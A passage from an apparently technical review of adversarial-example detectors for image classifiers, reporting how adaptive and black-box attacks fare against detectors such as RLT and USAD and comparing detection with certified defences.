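In 99.8% of the PGD examples, the direction that strengthened the attack pointed at least partly against the direction that made RT more normal, so strengthening the attack usually made RT more abnormal. LT showed no such pattern.

These measurements show the conflict for one feature near one kind of adversarial example, but they don't show that it exists everywhere an attacker might search. On clean images, where an attack begins, there was hardly any conflict. A cosine of −0.76 also allows changes that serve one goal without harming the other, and the low adaptive results for RLT confirm that attackers can find them.

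For some features, evading the detector may not conflict with the attack's other goal. The attacks that evaded Borji's Mahalanobis detector succeeded as often as those that didn't try to evade it. These attacks only had to keep the correct label, so the result doesn't directly apply to ordinary adversarial examples. But *Learning to Verify* found much the same for ordinary attacks and a simpler Mahalanobis distance, with the attacks passing the detector in 97% to 100% of cases.

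### Attackers with less knowledge

Many attackers don't know which detector a system uses or can't see inside the classifier. Yun and colleagues tested an attacker who could only send images to the classifier and read its outputs, and who ignored the detector, RLT. This attacker reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%. With RLT in place, system robust accuracy was 97.6% at a 5% false positive rate.

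Detection can therefore be very effective against someone who isn't trying to evade it, but one test suggests that it may not offer much protection when the attacker knows something about the detector. Attackers who aimed at only one of RLT's two scores reduced its system robust accuracy to 72% or 73% at an FPR of 50%, compared with 69% for attackers who aimed at the combined score. Differences this small could be due to chance, so knowing half of the detector was nearly as useful as knowing all of it.

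Secrecy is also hard to rely on when the method is public. The code for RLT is freely available, so a defender could keep only the trained networks and the threshold secret.

### Making attacks more expensive

A detector that an informed attacker can evade may still make the attack harder. RLT's system robust accuracy under the second adaptive attack was 75% at a perturbation limit of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and 34% at 8/255, so evading it reliably took a larger perturbation. Evading USAD required smaller batches or fewer adversarial inputs per batch. The verifier stopped roughly 43% to 49% of $L_\infty$ attacks that would almost always have passed the simpler detectors.

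How useful this is depends on what happens after an alarm. If attempts were independent and each had a 57% chance of passing the verifier, an attacker with two attempts would get through 82% of the time. If the first alarm blocked the account, the chance would stay at 57%. The researchers showed only that the attacks they tried take more effort, and a better attack may take less.

Certified defences avoid this uncertainty because their developers prove a minimum accuracy against every attack within the budget. Tramèr compares a certified classifier with a certified detector on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, the classifier's guaranteed accuracy was 33% and the detector's was 37%, so the option to reject an input gave an advantage of only four percentage points.
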